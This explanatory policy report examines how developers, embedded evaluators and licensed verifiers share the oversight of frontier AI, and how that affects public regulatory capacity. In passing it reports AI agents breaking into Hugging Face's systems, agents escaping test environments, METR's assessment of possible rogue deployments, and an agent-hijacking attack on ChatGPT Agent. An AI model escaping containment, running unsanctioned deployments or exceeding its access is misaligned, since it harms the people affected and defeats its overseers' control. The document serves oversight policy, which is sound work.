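# Private and Independent Oversight of AI Safety and Its Effect on Public Regulatory Capacity

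## What does it mean to oversee AI safety outside public agencies?

Overseeing AI safety means finding out whether an advanced AI system could cause severe harm, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and acting on that decision. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, public agencies do a large part of this work. In AI, the developers do much of it themselves under safety frameworks, which are published documents that state which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Outside evaluators do some of it at the developers' invitation, and new laws also give a role to private verifiers. A private verifier is any non-government body, for profit or not, that checks a developer's systems or safety claims.

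These private checks can catch dangerous models and still weaken the government's ability to oversee AI over the years, or miss them and end up strengthening it. A careful private audit may keep one model from doing damage but reassure the legislature so much that it puts off hiring anyone who could examine the next. A botched audit may cause a scandal that prompts the legislature to fund an agency well.

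### The tasks

Suppose that a developer, Larkfield, wants to release a new model, and that people worry it could help someone with little training break into a hospital's computer network. Overseeing the release takes at least six tasks:

1. Setting the standard: deciding how much help is too much, and which test measures it.
2. Collecting evidence: running the test, reading internal records, interviewing staff.
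3. Judging the evidence: deciding whether the model stays under the limit, and whether the tests were good enough to tell.
4. Checking the checker: finding out whether whoever judged was competent, saw enough, and had no reason to please Larkfield.
5. Publishing: deciding what outsiders learn.
6. Enforcing: making Larkfield delay, repair or withdraw the model, or pay a fine.

The first four tasks follow *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and left out publication and enforcement for brevity. Industries divide the tasks between public and private bodies very differently. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

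Collecting evidence and judging it call for different skills, though people often treat them as one task. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and expects that third parties will need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right, an agency could let others do most of the testing and still judge the results itself, provided its staff can tell a good test from a bad one.

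Publishing also matters because an agency that receives only an assessor's conclusion gets little that would help its own staff examine the next model. An assessor can read a developer's secrets and then tell the public only that things look fine. Buck Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering". He doesn't mean it as an insult, because the practice lets an assessor answer a question while protecting commercial information.

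### Who can do them

Five kinds of body could take on these tasks: the developer, a verifier that the developer pays, an independent non-profit, a licensed verifier, and a public agency. A licensed verifier, also called an independent verification organization (IVO), is a private body that a government licenses or designates to judge developers against publicly set goals. For Larkfield's release the possibilities look like this:

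| Task | Developer | Paid verifier | Independent non-profit | Licensed verifier | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Writes a limit into its safety framework | Proposes a test that Larkfield may decline | Publishes a limit of its own | Turns a public goal into a concrete test | Writes the limit into a rule |
| Collecting evidence | Runs hacking tests in-house | Runs the tests in its contract | Tests the public version, or an earlier one if Larkfield agrees | Tests with the access its licence secures | Runs its own tests or demands records |
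| Judging it | Management decides on its safety team's advice | Gives its client an opinion | Issues a rating | Certifies the model or refuses | Makes a binding finding |
| Checking the checker | Vets an evaluator before hiring it | Reviews Larkfield's in-house testers | Repeats a verifier's published tests | Reviews another verifier's files | Inspects verifiers and cancels licences |
| Publishing | Releases its own summary | Releases what the contract allows | Releases what it found, unless it signed a secrecy agreement | Releases what the law requires | Releases its findings, minus secrets |
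| Enforcing | Delays its own release | Withholds its sign-off | Criticises Larkfield in public | Withdraws its certificate | Orders a delay or imposes a fine |

Real arrangements combine entries from different columns. Larkfield might set the limit, hire a firm to run the tests and publish a summary, leaving the agency only the summary to read. Or the agency might set the limit, buy the testing from the same firm and judge the results itself. Both count as private involvement in oversight, but the agency's staff would learn far more from the second.

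An organization's legal form is only a partial guide to its independence. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, grades an assessor's independence from low to high according to who controls which systems it examines, what questions it may ask and what it may disclose. By that measure, a non-profit that needs Larkfield's permission for all three is less independent than its charter suggests.

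Stein and colleagues rate public bodies highly for independence, and for access where they hold legal mandates and security clearances. But public bodies have inflexible resources and build expertise only when the public cares about the risk. Auditors chosen by the company they audit can expand quickly and hire specialists, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want the next contract. These are idealised types, and the study looked at how industries match auditors to risks. It did not measure which arrangements work best.

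### State capacity

Lindvall and Teorell (2017), in *State Capacity as Power*, define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. By this definition, a government that bans models above a certain risk limit has capacity to the extent that the ban keeps those models off the market, however strict its wording.

Lindvall and Teorell name revenue, human capital (a well-trained and reliable workforce) and information as the three main resources that strengthen the link. For an AI regulator, human capital is more useful when split into staff and skill, because twenty lawyers and twenty machine-learning engineers can do different things. Legal power also belongs on the list. Lindvall and Teorell treat coercion as an instrument that the resources make effective, but an agency's engineers will have little to examine if the agency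 has no right to demand a developer's records. State capacity to regulate AI therefore has five parts: staff, skill, information, money and legal power.

The parts of regulatory capacity depend on one another. In *The origins of state capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) found in an economic model that legal capacity and the capacity to tax are typically complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. In bank regulation, the Basel II rules required large international banks to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts that regulators had the legal power and the documents but lacked the technical skill to assess whether the models did what the banks claimed, a gap that became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008.

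Capacity is a stock, meaning that what a government has today depends on what it built earlier. Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2010), in *Weak States And Steady States*, an early draft of an article they published in 2013, write this down for the power to tax. Some fraction δ of the stock wears away in each period, and the government can add to it at a cost:

capacity next year = (1 − δ) × capacity this year + new investment

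An agency with 20 expert testers that loses a tenth of them each year would have to hire two a year to stay the same size. If it hired nobody, fewer than half would remain after seven years. Money spent on hiring cannot go to current services, and the benefit comes later, perhaps when a rival party is in power. In the model, a country with weak checks and balances and frequent changes of power can become a permanent "weak state" that provides too few public goods.

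The model is about taxation, so it applies to an AI regulator only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. Lindvall and Teorell likewise argue that governments in general cannot create a high-quality civil service from scratch in a short time. If anything, δ should be larger for AI, because testers' knowledge becomes outdated as models change and is also lost when testers leave.

### Legitimacy

Capacity lets a government prevail over people who would rather not comply. Many people comply without being forced because they accept the government's right to decide, and that acceptance is legitimacy. Lindvall and Teorell keep legitimacy separate from capacity so that researchers can study how each affects the other. In an example they take from the political scientist Margaret Levi, most taxpayers pay willingly because they believe others do too, so the tax office can concentrate its inspectors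 on likely evaders. Similarly, an AI agency would need fewer court orders and could do more with the same staff if developers accepted its findings.

A body's empirical legitimacy is the extent to which people believe it has the right to decide, which researchers can measure through surveys and behaviour. Its normative legitimacy depends on whether that right is justified, for instance because voters can remove the people in charge or those affected can appeal. The public might widely trust a respected non-profit that nobody elected and whose ratings nobody can appeal, yet have little trust in an agency with a clear mandate from parliament. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* warns that governments unable to deploy digital systems lose authority to private actors "by default, not by democratic choice". This concern is normative because it would apply even if the public were content with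 the transfer.

### Parallel structures

In foreign aid, organisations that do a government's work alongside it are called "parallel". Donors often set up a project implementation unit, a dedicated office that manages the project they fund. The OECD's *2008 Survey on Monitoring the Paris Declaration* (2008) counts such a unit as parallel when it exists at the donor's request and operates outside the country's own institutional and administrative structures. According to its chapter on Nigeria, donors wanted these units because they doubted that the government could carry out projects, and because they wanted speed and their own purchasing rules. The OECD judged that parallel units can establish good practice in the short term, but in the long run often undermine efforts to build national capacity, distort salaries and weaken accountability.

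Governments and donors agreed in the *Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness* (2005) to avoid parallel units as far as possible. EuropeAid's *Review of Donor Agencies’ Policies and Guidelines on TC and PIUs* (2008) gives a baseline of 1,832 parallel units in 34 countries, and the target was 611 by 2010. A unit can receive outside money without being parallel. Aris and Hubbard (2015), in *Can Donor PIUs Support Country Systems?*, studied a World Bank unit for school investments in Malaysia that sat inside the government.

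For AI, the term "parallel structure" needs a slightly wider meaning, covering any organisation outside the regular public administration that performs a task the state performs or people would expect it to perform. An evaluator working at a developer's invitation closely resembles the aid case, because an outsider chose it and it answers to no ministry. A licensed verifier resembles it less, since the state created the role. Outside experts on loan to an agency, working under its officials, would not be a parallel structure.

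### Compared with what?

A private verifier can substitute for the state, complement it, or fill a gap. It substitutes for the state when it does work that an agency would otherwise do. It complements the state when both are at work and each makes the other more useful, as when officials use a verifier's test results to decide which models to examine themselves. It fills a gap when no agency was doing the task or was going to. Economists call it crowding out when outside provision reduces what the government itself provides, and crowding in when outside provision increases what the government provides.

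All of these depend on what the agency would have done had the private body not existed. The agency in the earlier example has 20 testers and loses a tenth of them each year. If private verifiers appear and the legislature pays for one new tester a year, the agency has about 16 after five years. If the legislature would have paid for four a year without the verifiers, the agency would have had about 28, so the verifiers left it with 12 fewer testers. If the legislature would have paid for none, the agency would have had about 12, so the verifiers left it with 4 more. An observer who knows only that the agency has 16 testers cannot tell which of these happened. Headcount is also just one part of capacity, and an agency might lose testers while it gains information from the verifiers' reports.

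*The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025) examines whether a non-governmental organisation (NGO) offering basic health care in rural Uganda crowded the government's service out or in. The NGO entered villages chosen at random, so the other villages show what would have happened without it. According to an earlier version of the study (2020), the NGO recruited one worker per village. In villages that already had a government health worker, it hired that worker about half the time. Infant mortality rose where it did so, and health improved where it hired somebody else. Health also improved in villages that had had no government health worker, but more schools closed there, probably because the NGO had given teachers part-time work and so drawn staff from another public service. The NGO did not choose whom to hire at random, so the researchers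 treat the comparison between villages where it hired the government's worker and villages where it hired somebody else as descriptive.

No one has randomly assigned private AI verifiers to governments, so researchers have to infer what governments would have done without them from argument and comparison with other fields. The answer depends on the time horizon, because a legislature that would have done nothing this year might have acted three years later, after an accident.

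The central question is how public agencies change in the longer term when developers, the evaluators they invite and the verifiers that governments license carry out AI oversight. Do the agencies end up with more or less of the staff, skill, information, money and legal power they need to regulate AI than they would otherwise have had? Does the public become more or less willing to accept the agencies' right to decide, and with what justification?

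## Who checks frontier AI developers today?

As of December 2026, frontier developers set most of the limits on their own models, run most of the tests and judge the results. Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Government scientists in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Most of the officials who can compel developers to act work in other government offices, and they don't always consult the scientists before using that power.

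### The developers' own tests

OpenAI tests its models under its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and treats outside testing as a supplement. Outside teams examined how long GPT-5 could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could hack. Anthropic also runs its own tests for deception, new abilities and misuse such as fraud, and brings in outside organisations to run more.

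Both companies also decide for themselves what the results mean. In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, reviewed the argument using some unpublished material. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decided what to do with the models.

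OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has the authority to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee formally requested a delay twice and that nobody at the company pushed back. The campaign notes that outsiders know little about when or why the committee used this power.

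### METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This makes the team embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share it when the stakes are high enough.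 Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

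Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

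Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. For public capacity, the main difference is that bank examiners work for the state. What they learn helps their agency supervise other banks, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. The six people from METR work for a non-profit that Anthropic invited, so a public agency gains their experience only if it later hires them or buys their advice.

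Redactions can also leave the public with very little to check. On 5 November METR published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and employee interviews. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself explained much of the change. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

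Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report's opening note, Anthropic left METR free to state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He may be right on both points, but an agency with only the published version has to take the estimate largely on trust. Buck Shlegeris had this problem in mind when he wrote of "evidence-laundering". The October terms for the embedded team allow fewer redactions, so the team should be able to show more of its evidence.

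### OpenAI's four assessors

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details alarmed the field. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected most of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

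| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
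| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. In Apollo's case, the redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm.

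The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete report. Everyone else, including any public agency that relies on publication, will receive a redacted version.

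Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. She argued that conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

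Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that the agreements are voluntary and the assessors credible, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

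The agreements also fall short of what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends: continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. AI companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing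 costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

So METR and Transluce have little financial reason to please the developers they examine, but they depend on those developers for permission. Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). METR sometimes tests models without the developer's help, including two by the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it can only do this after a model is released, and these tests reveal nothing about how a company uses its models internally.

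Evaluators largely oversee themselves. METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce will document its working conditions under an AI Evaluator Forum standard. These practices help readers spot a compromised assessment, but neither gives a public agency any say in who is competent to assess a frontier developer.

### Government testers in Washington and London

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment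 work at OpenAI. But the centre depends on voluntary agreements, and neither developers nor other federal officials are legally required to listen to it.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is larger. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in the summer, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times in November, probably because they used different figures for CAISI's budget. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's budget to about $15 million, the figure that IFP, a think tank, also uses. At roughly $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is nearly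 six times $15 million and between eight and nine times $10 million. The loan will run out, so $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

Funding matters in testing AI models partly because cheap tests can mislead. UK AISI warned in July that tests with a small computing budget may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

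In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget pays for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Part of the state's new ability to study AI risks will therefore depend on contributions from the companies that create those risks.

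Like CAISI, UK AISI could not force Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, to let it test a model before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that the institute gets early access because developers respect it. That respect depends on staff, whom a government can lose through neglect or reorganisation. In July, the new Burnham government disbanded the institute's parent department. The peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that the replacement would need 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

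UK AISI has influence within the UK government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its results with regulators, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has had much less influence within the US government, as the events of 2026 showed.

### The American government in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted a few months. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

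In June, Executive Order 14409 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Both were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

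CAISI played only a small part in this. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the withdrawal, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. Politico had named seven officials in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday, but the pressure to reopen access came from the treasury secretary and the chief of staff.

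The Commerce Department had the power to compel developers and used it to take two models off the market. It also employed people who could test the models, but no rule required the officials with that power to consult them. State capacity in Lindvall and Teorell's sense is weak when officials can ban a model without knowing whether it is the dangerous one. A larger budget for CAISI would not fix this by itself. A bill that the House science committee took up in late June would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private verifiers.

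Also in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In September leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with independent evaluators. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor the developers. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an unclear mission if the largest companies are also being encouraged to hire their own.

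By November CAISI had no permanent director, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The administration was also refusing to release information about the framework under Executive Order 14409 (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November), so outsiders cannot tell what role the framework gives CAISI.

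State governments also have legal power over AI developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Legal power in Brussels

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis than CAISI or UK AISI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Unlike with METR or UK AISI, a developer that dislikes the AI Office's questions cannot simply end the relationship.

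The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over some of the most worrying behaviour, because it happens before a model reaches the market.

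The AI Office also buys some of its technical knowledge. Its contract with METR covers methods for assessing loss of control, a subject METR also works on for developers. Under the contract, the Office chooses the questions, which it cannot do for the reports that developers allow METR to publish.

### What public and private evaluators have found

Government testers have mostly found flaws in particular products. In 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. Its team first thought that OpenAI's protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working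 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes these findings and presents them as a success for voluntary cooperation. More recently, according to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that nobody published, so the comparison reflects the visibility of its work more than its skill.

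Private evaluators have published more about the developers themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to non-public information. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. Such a report would be useful to a government agency because it compares four companies and helps officials see where to look. But METR could write it only because all four companies agreed to take part.

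Private evaluators can also lack the time and staff for the work they take on. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The British government set aside £40 million in its autumn budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, a state body that will investigate such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

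## What do new laws hand to private verifiers?

In the United States, new laws and bills give private verifiers most of the work of collecting and judging evidence about AI models. Public officials keep the power to license verifiers and punish developers, but their agencies gain few staff who could tell whether a verifier did its job well. California and Illinois have passed such laws. The most ambitious scheme, the federal FRONTIER Act, is still a bill, and one of its two authors is rewriting it.

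### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers by the size of their models and their business.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or begun to | None |
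| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Annual audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the past three years | Annual audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and no outsider would have to examine it. The government could raise these thresholds later but not lower them.

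An annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass. A licensed verifier would have the broader job of judging whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they provide enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

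Deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable is partly a political judgement. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, which is ten deaths on average. They could still disagree about whether faster drug research would be worth that risk, and no test of the model would settle the disagreement. Legislatures and agencies usually make such trade-offs, and voters can eventually remove the people responsible. Under the bill, a private organisation would make these decisions first, using methods that an official had approved.

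### Hiring, licensing and punishing a verifier

The developer would choose and hire both the auditor and the verifier. The annual auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

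The Under Secretary would also grant the licences, after finding that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The applicant would propose the benchmarks and methods in that plan, so the government would approve tests without having to design or run them. Annual auditors would not need a licence, only "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

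Officials would see far more than they do under today's voluntary arrangements. At least every six months, a licensed verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the unredacted version and the files behind it, so redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's acceleration study could not keep the verifier's evidence from them.

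The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days, and the original would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The text on annual audits is muddled, because one clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted report while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publishing.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. The same would apply if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a finding, but a licensed verifier would carry it out. The government could therefore hire one private body to check another's work, and its own staff might never examine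 a model.

Losing the licence is almost the only penalty a verifier would face. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine for doing so. It also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except if someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Lawsuits sometimes expose failures that an agency has missed, so this immunity would leave the Under Secretary with more failures to find.

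The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, would report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the AI industry and what keeps competitors out of the market.

### The new office

The Under Secretary's office appears in a single line of the bill's definitions. Within 180 days, it would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers, and the criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. It would then have to review incident reports, grant and revoke licences, and receive audits and assessments.

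The bill gives the office no money for this. The office could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would have put CAISI in charge of licensing. That draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

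Even after authorising the $100 million, Congress might never have provided it. The essay also concedes that legislators will have to establish and fund the office somehow before the bill can work. As introduced, though, the bill would give the government more legal power and information without the staff, skill or money to use them.

A slow office could also delay the whole scheme. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if the office licensed nobody. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, the duty would begin about a year and a half after the bill became law.

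### Emergency orders

The power to stop a model would stay entirely with the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

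No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That would rule out a repeat of June's improvised use of export controls, at least where the stated reason was imminent catastrophe. Nobody in June had to listen to the government's own testers either, and this would only partly fix that weakness. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the Secretary had published methods for making one, and a provisional order would not require one at all.

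### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher rank, the independent verification organization, for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

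Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit. A developer that wants one chooses and pays its own auditor. From 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls needed to comply with California law must register, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The state's Government Operations Agency keeps the register and designates the verifiers. It can suspend or end a designation, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the auditor's case to the state's attorney general.

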